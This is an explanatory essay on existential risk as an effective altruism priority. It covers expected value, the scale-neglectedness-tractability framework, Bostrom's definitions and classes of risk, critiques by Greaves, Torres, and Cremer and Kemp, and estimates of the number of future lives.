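# Existential risk as a priority in effective altruism: Bostrom's definition, six hazards, and the comparison with global health and animal welfare

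## What does it mean to call existential risk a top priority?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of the good futures open to it. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out how to help others as much as possible with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. Many of them have concluded that reducing existential risk does more good than almost anything else a person could pay for or work on. The concept and the movement have separate origins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in 2002, and Beard and Torres (2024), in their history *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, connect the field's later expansion with the growth of effective altruism after 2009.

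According to the introductory essay *What is effective altruism?*, some charities help a hundred or even a thousand times as many people as others do with the same resources. If so, the choice of what to fund matters a great deal, and effective altruists put much of their effort into it. They also try to give everyone's interests equal weight, wherever and whenever a person lives.

Their causes mostly fall into three groups. In global health, the standard example is the insecticide-treated bednet. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in the early 2020s that bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments of rich countries will often spend over $1 million to save one. In animal welfare, the main concern is factory farming. Nearly 10 billion animals a year pass through factory farms in the United States. Pet shelters there receive around $5 billion a year, while campaigns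 against factory farming receive about $97 million. Work on existential risk includes pandemic prevention and research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in line with human values, and most of the people it might benefit do not exist yet.

### Expected value

Researchers can count the results of a bednet programme but not the number of extinctions averted, because a world in which someone prevented a catastrophe looks much like one in which none was coming. Effective altruists therefore compare the two kinds of work by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

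Suppose a donor can fund either a health programme that is certain to save 200 lives or a research project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 50,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected value of the programme is 200 lives, and that of the research is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 lives. A donor who goes by expected value chooses the research, even though it will probably save nobody.

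80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, applies the method to extinction in *The case for reducing existential risks*. If the world has 10 billion people in the middle of the century and the chance of everyone dying is 3 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 300 million. The credibility of this estimate depends on whether 3 per cent is a sensible figure.

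People can reason this way without being much alarmed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008) about a book on global catastrophes he had contributed to, reported that only nuclear war gave him pause. He still thought the subject worth studying. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000.

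### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Expected value shows how to weigh outcomes but not where to look for good opportunities. For that, effective altruists ask how large a problem is (scale), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness) and how much of it extra resources would solve (tractability). As EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts, Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a product of three ratios:

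**good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)**

The ratios stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

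An invented example shows how the parts work. Suppose that solving a problem completely would give people 1,000,000 more years of healthy life, so each percentage point solved is worth 10,000 years. Suppose also that doubling the money spent on it would solve 10 per cent of the problem, or roughly 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra money. If donors now spend $10 million a year, an extra 1 per cent costs $100,000 and yields 1,000 years of healthy life, at $100 per year of life. If they instead spend $1 billion a year, an extra 1 per cent costs $10 million and yields the same 1,000 years, at $10,000 each. The problem is equally large and equally hard to solve in both cases, but an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good in the second because donors already spend 100 times as much.

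For this reason the framework compares how much good the next dollar would do on each problem, not the problems as a whole. Donors fund the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which works extremely well but already has vigorous support from governments and large foundations, so a new donor may find little left to add. By contrast, very few institutes work on the causes of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, but many scientists believe that ageing is very hard to prevent.

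The formula suits some problems better than others. Its last ratio is the inverse of current spending, so if tractability stays fixed, the value of a dollar halves whenever spending doubles. This happens exactly when returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same additional amount of the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are the most likely pattern for whole problem areas. But a new field may need a certain number of researchers before it produces anything, in which case early dollars achieve less than later ones. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", meaning how existing work changes the value of additional work, so that the framework also covers problems with constant or increasing returns.

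Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score. Analysts can look at what past spending on malaria or HIV achieved, but for a catastrophe that has never happened they rely on judgement, ideally backed by a survey of experts. According to the introductory post *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the equation, and most use it as a way of thinking.

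80,000 Hours did score problems numerically, on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. Much of the final ranking depends on how it chose to compare unlike problems. Its table treats reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Someone who cares less about future generations would weigh these differently and could get a different ranking from the same facts. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend heavily on a person's values. It also warns that an analyst can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. For example, "malaria" will score higher than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. The raw scores implied that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, which the organisation's staff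 did not believe. They were reasonably confident that one problem ranked above another when the gap was four points, nominally a hundredfold difference, and treated a gap of three or less as a close call.

### Three meanings of "priority"

People who call existential risk a top priority may mean that it is the world's largest problem, that reducing it is the best use of the next dollar, or that nothing else is worth funding.

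To show that existential risk is the largest problem, one must estimate how likely a catastrophe is and describe what would be lost. One doesn't need to show that anything can be done about it. If physicists discovered that the Sun would explode next year, the explosion would be the largest problem anyone had ever faced, but spending money on it would be futile.

A claim about where the next dollar should go needs evidence about who is already doing the work, what remains undone, and how much additional work would reduce the risk. The answer can change as funding grows, even if the danger stays the same, so a ranking made at one level of funding needs new support at a much higher one. In an essay, 80,000 Hours wrote that it might switch to a different issue if the resources going into existential risk grew a hundredfold. The essay used spending figures from about 2017 and put AI safety research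 at around $10 million a year, so a hundredfold increase for that field would mean $1 billion a year.

The claim that nothing else deserves funding is much harder to defend. It requires showing that, despite diminishing returns, each additional dollar for existential risk does more good than it would anywhere else, and that the moral assumptions behind the ranking are secure enough to justify funding nothing else. 80,000 Hours instead recommends that a large group of people spread out over several problems, which it calls the portfolio approach.

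A donation of $1,000 is too small to run into diminishing returns, so a donor can reasonably give all of it to whichever cause looks best without thinking that everyone else should do the same. A foundation with billions cannot reason this way, because each of its grants changes what the next one will achieve.

### Where the six hazards come from

The six hazards are pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear technology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and totalitarianism. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) includes all of them among more than twenty scenarios. Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, by which he meant building tiny self-replicating machines, came first, and nuclear war came second. Third was the possibility that the world is a computer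 simulation and that someone will switch it off. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) was fourth, an engineered germ fifth and natural disease ninth.

Six years later, the edited volume *Global catastrophic risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) included at least one chapter on each of the six hazards. It covered any disaster that could do serious harm across the world, including those that would not cause extinction.

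| Hazard | Bostrom's entry | Chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Naturally occurring disease | Edwin Dennis Kilbourne on plagues and pandemics |
| Biotechnology | Genetically engineered biological agent | Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba on biotechnology and biosecurity |
| Nuclear technology | Nuclear holocaust | Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war; Gary Ackerman and William Potter on nuclear terrorism |
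| Nanotechnology | Deliberate misuse; accidental misuse ("gray goo") | Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder on nanotechnology |
| Artificial intelligence | Badly programmed superintelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI as a positive and negative factor |
| Totalitarianism | Repressive totalitarian global regime | Bryan Caplan on the totalitarian threat |

The six hazards are a selection from the volume, which also has chapters on supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, exploding stars, climate change and social collapse. Five of the six arise from human technology or politics, which fits Bostrom's view that the gravest risks of the next century or two come from human activity. The exception is natural pandemics, but he pointed to travel, the food trade and crowded cities as reasons a new disease might now spread further.

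Introductions to effective altruism tend to name fewer hazards. *Our final century?*, a unit of an introductory course, uses a human-made pandemic as its main example, and the reading sequence *Part 6* covers only AI and biotechnology. 80,000 Hours mentions all six, but at very different lengths. It discusses nuclear war, pandemics and AI in detail, and describes "atomic manufacturing", a form of nanotechnology, as less imminent in a single sentence. Near the end, it mentions a permanent totalitarian government as one way humanity might survive into a terrible future.

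Beard and Torres's history helps explain why nanotechnology was so prominent at the start. They describe a first wave of researchers with a transhumanist outlook, who hoped to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits and worried about the dangers of the same technologies. The wave tied to effective altruism came later. The list therefore reflects what a particular group of thinkers worried about in the early 2000s, and a hazard's place on it is weak evidence of how dangerous it is today.

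The six hazards also overlap. A laboratory could engineer the germ that starts a pandemic. Bostrom suggested that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might use it to set up a world government, which would be both an AI catastrophe and a totalitarian one. Adding up separate probability estimates for each hazard therefore risks counting such events twice.

### The claims to test

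The argument for giving existential risk priority depends on five claims:

1. The loss would be vast.
2. It would be permanent.
3. It is likely enough to matter.
4. Few people work on preventing it.
5. More work would make it less likely.

Much of the special weight that advocates give to existential risk comes from the permanence of the loss, rather than its size. *What is effective altruism?* puts the COVID-19 death toll at over 21 million, and humanity recovered. A far worse plague could kill billions and still leave survivors who rebuilt, so the loss, though dreadful, would not be permanent.

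In the framework's terms, the size, permanence and probability of the loss make up scale, the shortage of people working on the problem is neglectedness, and the effect of additional work is tractability. Advocates rely on the fact that the three multiply, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. 80,000 Hours concedes that existential risk looks worse on tractability than global health, where decades of evidence show what works, but replies that scale and neglectedness more than compensate. This argument holds only if additional work reduces the risk and advocates haven't overestimated its effect too badly. If a donor's money lowers the probability of catastrophe by a tenth as much as advocates suppose, it does a tenth as much good, and if it has no effect on the probability, or raises it, the case fails however large the future is.

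## What exactly did Bostrom define?

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded the definition to cover any risk that intelligent life from Earth will meet a "premature" end, or will suffer a permanent and drastic loss of its "potential for desirable future development".

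The word "premature" excludes an end that comes after humanity has had its future. No civilisation can outlast the universe's supply of usable energy, and Bostrom counts one as a success if it has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then. The word "desirable" makes explicit what he had taken for granted in 2002, that the potential is for something good.

Both versions define existential risk, while the event itself is an existential catastrophe. A risk can exist even if the event turns out to be impossible. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody at the time knew enough to rule out that outcome.

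### Scope and severity

Bostrom arrived at the concept by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. His 2002 grid has six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, so a life sentence in prison counts as terminal.

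Ageing does not fit this grid well. It kills everyone, which makes it global and terminal, yet humanity carries on. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) says this case prompted Bostrom to add generations to the scale. In the 2013 version, scope runs from personal, local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are pan-generational and crushing.

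Torres objects that the new scale mixes space with time. A heritable mutation may affect one person today and thousands of descendants later, so it's personal in space but trans-generational in time. Torres would separate the two and require an existential catastrophe to be global in space, trans-generational in time and terminal in severity. This grid is tidier, though it classifies the standard examples the same way.

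*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the more serious complaint that Bostrom's typology excludes genocide from existential risk by definition, because genocide destroys one people rather than all of humanity. The typology also puts mass suffering across the planet in a lesser category if humanity survives it. Bostrom said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and he called a conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule extremely horrible. But he also wrote that the worst disasters in history were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The typology by itself shows only whether humanity could recover from a disaster. Ranking disasters by importance also requires the premise that the loss of the future outweighs the suffering of people alive at the time, which needs its own defence.

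### Permanent and drastic

Because the loss must be permanent, even a plague that set civilisation back 10,000 years would not be an existential catastrophe if people then rebuilt and lived on for a billion years with the same prospects. Humanity would have lost only a hundred-thousandth of its time. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years brief in this context.

The loss must also be drastic. If a mistake made the whole future 2 per cent worse, the damage would be permanent and might be enormous in total, but most of humanity's potential would remain. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* calls such losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that the name does not make them unimportant.

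An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, compares a world that permanently gives up further technological progress with a child whose parents choose not to educate it. The child does not suffer at the time, but the parents may have deprived it of most of the life it could have had. A catastrophe could also happen slowly or without anyone noticing.

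### Why "humanity" does not mean Homo sapiens

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. At present only Homo sapiens qualifies, but he sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what people have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, Homo sapiens would no longer exist, but that would not necessarily be bad. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

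The broad definition may not cover every case of human extinction. Torres imagines that someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and the copies become superintelligent, kill every human being and prosper among the stars. Because these beings are intelligent and originate from Earth, Earth-originating intelligent life has not died out. If its potential consists in technology and growth, it has not lost that either. Torres concludes that the definition should refer to the present population or any future population that we care about.

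Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and adds sentience to the description, so that the survival of machines without feelings would not count as the survival of humanity. This doesn't settle Torres's case, since the extremist's copies might well be sentient. Bostrom could still call their future a catastrophe if it held little of value. But if it held a great deal of value, his definition gives no reason to call the killing of everyone alive an existential catastrophe, however wrong the killing was.

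### The classes of existential risk

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, whose names recall T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. He defined three of them in terms of "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has raised human capacities far beyond their present limits.

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. For example, a terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills everyone.
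- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after people have used up the coal and oil that are easiest to reach, leaving the survivors unable to industrialise again.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One person whose mind runs on a computer might outpace everyone else and arrange the world to suit that person's own preferences.
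- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Its members might race to colonise space, with success going to those who spend everything on sending out more probes.

Bostrom instead defines the 2013 classes in terms of technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He expects that a mature civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly, whether or not it chooses to.

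| Class (2013) | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A pandemic leaves no survivors |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people |
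| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys it |

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of stagnation. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, level off, or repeatedly collapse and recover. He finds endless cycles implausible because they need a cause strong enough to bring down every civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. He also describes two forms of flawed realisation, in which a mature civilisation either never puts its powers to good use or begins well but is bound to degenerate.

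The new classes don't match the old ones one for one. Extinction no longer has to be sudden. Two of the 2002 whimpers are now in different classes from each other, with the wasteful race to colonise space counted as a flawed realization and destruction by extraterrestrials as subsequent ruination. A world dictatorship is a case of stagnation if it freezes technology, and a flawed realization if it reaches technological maturity and then wastes it.

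Only the first three classes matter for current decisions, because in Bostrom's view people today can do nothing about ruination after maturity except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

### Potential or expected value?

Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice*. Convergence Analysis quotes him as defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

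*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed a different definition and tested definitions against two imaginary dictatorships. In one, a regime with mass surveillance rules the Earth for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If an existential catastrophe just means extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe is the takeover, which is the better answer.

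The other regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. People have the same reasons to prevent this takeover, so it would be strange not to count it as an existential catastrophe. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose a definition that allows for degrees, under which any event counts if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". The takeover qualifies because it makes a good future far less likely. Losing the remaining hope of escape would be a second catastrophe. Escaping would be what they call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future, as the origin of life may have done.

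Greaves turns this idea into an inequality. In words, an event C is an existential catastrophe if the expected value lost through C is greater than a large fraction of what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly. In symbols:

**E(V) − E(V given C) > α × (E(V) − E(V given X))**

E(V) is the expected value of the world, including its future, given present evidence. X is immediate, painless extinction, and α is the large fraction. She mentions 90 per cent for α but also thinks 50 per cent is reasonable.

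Suppose the value of the world after immediate extinction is 0 and its expected value today is 100. A dictatorship then takes over. It has a 99 per cent chance of lasting, in which case the value is 20, and a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, which would bring the value back to 100. The expected value is now 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8, a loss of 79.2. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, which makes the threshold 50, but not if α is 90 per cent, which makes it 90. A pandemic that lowered the expected value from 100 to 98 would not be an existential catastrophe at either threshold, however many people it killed. The choice of zero doesn't affect these results, because adding 1,000 to every value leaves the differences unchanged.

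Greaves uses a similar case, a dictatorship with roughly a 1 per cent chance of overthrow, to ask what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship leaves humanity's potential intact, because it could still be overthrown. If it means how well things would go if humanity always chose the best course of action, it leaves out the cases that cause concern, because people fear a permanent dictatorship as a situation in which humanity will not act for the best. The remaining option is to weight the value of each possible future by its probability, which gives expected value. Greaves concludes that definitions by potential and by expected value are equivalent when "potential" has its most useful meaning, and that using the language of expected value directly is less confusing.

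She does keep Bostrom's requirement of permanence, and her preferred definition refers to "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Without that requirement, a sadist who created and tortured an astronomical number of people in this century could bring about an existential catastrophe even if everything returned to normal by 2200. She grants that the case is unrealistic. The purpose of the requirement is to keep the focus on losses that last for the whole future.

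Greaves's benchmark works only if early extinction would be very bad. Some people deny this because they think a loss must be a loss to someone, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. If extinction would raise the value of the world by 10, the right-hand side of the inequality would be negative, and an event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people with these views need a different benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

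### Secret lock-in

The phrase "given C" is ambiguous between two ways of supposing that something happens. Greaves illustrates the difference with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people, who keep hoping to overthrow it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made its rule permanent. The population might later discover this. Most people would say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that the discovery would only reveal it.

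Suppose that, before any discovery, the probability of lock-in, given the public's evidence, is 20 per cent. The future is worth 10 if the regime is locked in and 90 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 74. Let D be the event that the public gets compelling evidence of lock-in.

Conditioning on D means treating it as evidence. Anyone who learned that D had happened would raise the probability of lock-in, say to 95 per cent, and the expected value would fall from 74 to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14. If extinction is worth 0 and α is 50 per cent, the threshold is a loss of 37. The loss here is 60, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

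Counterfactual imaging instead evaluates D by what it would cause. It moves the probability of each possible world without D to the worlds that would result if D happened, holding fixed whatever D does not cause. A world with lock-in becomes a world with lock-in and a discovery, while a world without lock-in becomes one in which the public receives the same evidence but the evidence is misleading. The probability of lock-in stays at 20 per cent and the expected value stays at 74, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe. The takeover still does, because it caused the loss.

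Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she doubts that the choice would affect how anyone spends money. People probably can't make bad news about the regime less likely without also giving up the chance of good news. Another way to avoid the problem is to use objective chances instead of evidence, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. The chance of recovery was already close to zero before anyone found out, so the discovery doesn't lower it. But in a deterministic physics every event has a chance of 0 or 1, so the relevant chances would have to come from some higher-level theory of human affairs, and Greaves finds it unclear which one.

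### How much is "drastic"?

None of these definitions specifies how much of its potential humanity must lose. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, saying only that very little of the potential remains. Greaves thinks vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague. Cremer and Kemp (2024), two researchers who have worked in the field, criticise it in *Democratising Risk*. They consider the definitions too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment, and ask how severe the destruction must be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable an event must be before it counts as an existential risk.

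The vagueness matters little when choosing between grants, because an expected-value calculation uses the size of each possible loss. A loss of 79.2 counts as 79.2 whether or not it is classed as existential. The vagueness matters more for probability estimates. Two forecasters may both put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent and still disagree about what is likely to happen, because one includes dictatorships with a small chance of escape and the other leaves them out. Cremer and Kemp report that journalists have repeatedly mistaken Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe for an estimate of extinction risk alone.

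### Whose idea of a good future?

Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. We can tell whether humanity has died out or failed to reach technological maturity without making a moral judgement, but we need one to decide whether its mature civilisation is dismally flawed. He compares the concept with "democracy". A black hole is plainly not a democracy, but classifying some political systems requires taking a stand on values.

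Whether an outcome counts as an existential disaster can depend on the standard of desirability, as one of Bostrom's own examples from 2002 shows. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to benefit from a posthuman future. If "desirable" means desirable for them, a smooth and peaceful transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, since almost all of them would be dead. Bostrom left open which standard to use. Torres makes the same point about "potential". A transhumanist may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering, and Torres sees no fact that could settle the disagreement.

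Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has in practice settled this question in favour of technology. They call its prevailing outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most). Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this counts as permanent stagnation, which is in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

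The example is fair. Bostrom defines stagnation by technology alone, so the case counts as stagnation however good people's lives are. He adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, but he also describes the other classes as comparable to extinction in seriousness. But Cremer and Kemp overstate their case when they write that, under his scheme, anything short of fully exploiting available matter is a failure. He requires only the capability, not its use, and a reasonably large part of the potential is enough.

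One of Bostrom's two replies to worries about values starts from moral uncertainty. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect, and you don't know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. If you are sure the event would do no good but unsure whether it would do harm, you have a reason to prevent it. Similarly, people can treat an outcome as an existential risk when they reasonably judge that it might be terrible, even if they haven't settled which moral theory is true. This argument is sound for outcomes that nobody thinks good, but weaker for the sustainable billion years, which many people do think good.

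His other reply is that humanity should keep its options open. We may not yet know what the best futures are, or even be able to imagine them, so it makes sense to gain more knowledge, better cooperation and greater technological powers, without corrupting our values, before choosing. On this argument, technology matters because it widens the choice, and one can accept that without sharing any particular vision of posthuman life.

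The reply works for a low-technology world that could never change course. It doesn't show that anything has gone wrong in a world whose people could resume technological progress at any time but prefer not to. That world has kept its potential, so it isn't an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's general definition. But it never reaches technological maturity, so it counts as permanent stagnation under his classification. Convergence Analysis removes the conflict by distinguishing between losing potential and never using it well, a distinction missing from Bostrom's classes.

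Keeping options open also involves trade-offs. Cremer and Kemp point out that some good futures conflict with others, so people must choose between values before they have had time to reflect on them. Someone who hopes for a posthuman future may see a slowdown in technology as a threat, while someone content with human life as it is may see the technology itself as the threat. Bostrom agrees that more technology is not always safer, and that a civilisation could doom itself by gaining certain powers before it has enough insight and coordination.

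Cremer and Kemp propose separating the empirical study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethical study of which futures are worth having. Researchers could then estimate the chance of human extinction without first agreeing on humanity's purpose. The separation works well for a pandemic or a nuclear war but less well for totalitarianism, because judging which regimes would destroy humanity's prospects requires some view of what those prospects are. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Bostrom's own example of an uncontroversial case is such a dystopia, in which a small population lives in misery in a wrecked ecosystem and nobody uses the great technological powers available.

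## Why would the loss be so much greater than that of other disasters?

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known answer in 1984, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

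Most people are right if only deaths matter. In a world of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But the second war would also prevent every later generation from existing. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that billion years were a single day, the 5,000 years of recorded history would take up less than half a second.

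### Would the survivors recover?

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) show in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that Parfit's comparison depends on the unstated premise that the 80 million survivors would have a good chance of rebuilding the population. If the population stayed at 1 per cent of its former size for ever, the war would prevent 99 per cent of future lives as well as ending 99 per cent of present ones, and the difference between peace and that war would again be greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

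Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters by dividing the percentage of future lives lost by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction scores 1. A disaster that kills 10 per cent of people scores close to 0 if the population soon recovers, but 1 if it stays 10 per cent smaller permanently. If governments already spend their safety budgets in the best way for people alive now, an extra dollar does more long-run good when spent on preventing a disaster with a higher score. Without recovery, then, an extra dollar does as much good preventing the smaller disaster as preventing extinction.

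Whether the population recovers after a disaster depends on how people decide how many children to have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with plenty of land multiply until they reach the old limit. In a model where social norms fix family size, the population has no tendency to recover. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, the decision depends on wages and wealth, and a sudden loss of population can become permanent or even grow larger. A disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves wages unchanged, so survivors have no economic reason to raise larger families.

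These results apply over the long run only if the causes of family size stay stable for a very long time, and Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates. A population growing by just 0.01 per cent a year would go from 80 million back to 8 billion in about 46,000 years, a short time compared with a billion years. A permanent hundredfold reduction in population would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even though people survived. Small disasters with small permanent effects are harder cases for Parfit, because ranking extinction above them requires an argument about recovery rather than about the size of the future.

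### Counting future lives

Bostrom begins with the Earth alone. He supposes that a billion people could live on it sustainably for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). Dividing by 100 years per life gives 10¹⁶ lives. He then asks what it would be worth to lower the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

**10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives**

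In expected value, this minute reduction in risk is equivalent to saving 100 million people.

Settling space would greatly raise the total. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Across the part of the universe that humanity could reach, he gets about 10³⁴ years of life, or 10³² lives. His largest figure assumes that most future minds run on computers. A star could power about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If stars last 5 billion years on average, the total is about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

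Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give another set of estimates in *The case for strong longtermism*, taken from work by Toby Newberry.

| Where people live | How long | Future lives | Estimate used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Earth | 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ | Bostrom |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Reachable universe | 1 billion years per planet | 10³² | Bostrom |
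| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Reachable universe, digital minds | 5 billion years per star | 10⁵² | Bostrom |

The figure for biological people in our own galaxy is ten thousand times Bostrom's figure for the whole reachable universe, which shows how far the results depend on guesses about duration and crowding. Advocates don't need the guesses to be accurate, because the largest scenarios dominate the expected number of lives even if they are improbable. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. The expected number can still be large without space settlement or digital minds. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper,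 a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, is enough for 10¹⁴ expected lives.

### What the sum assumes

Bostrom states his moral assumptions openly and calls them a simplest case. Dropping any one of them changes the result of 10⁸ lives.

- Lives add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If the value of the whole future instead had a ceiling equal to a trillion lives, the result would be 10¹² × 10⁻⁸, or 10,000 lives.
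- The date of a life does not affect its value. If people's well-being counted for 0.1 per cent less with each year of delay, the entire future would have the weight of about 1,000 years. A billion people at a time would then amount to 10¹⁰ lives, and the result would be 100.
- Future lives are good on balance. If they are bad on balance, the result is negative, and lowering the risk does expected harm.
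- Creating a good life is as valuable as saving one. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the result is 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸, or 80 lives.

Advocates can relax the assumption that the value of lives adds up. Suppose that average well-being is what matters. Adding happy people to a small population soon stops raising the average by much. But if an enormous number of other beings exist whatever we do, each extra happy life shifts the average by nearly the same tiny amount, so their effects add up. Alexandrie and Eden credit this result to Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas. It helps the advocates' case only if such a background population exists and the new lives are better than its average.

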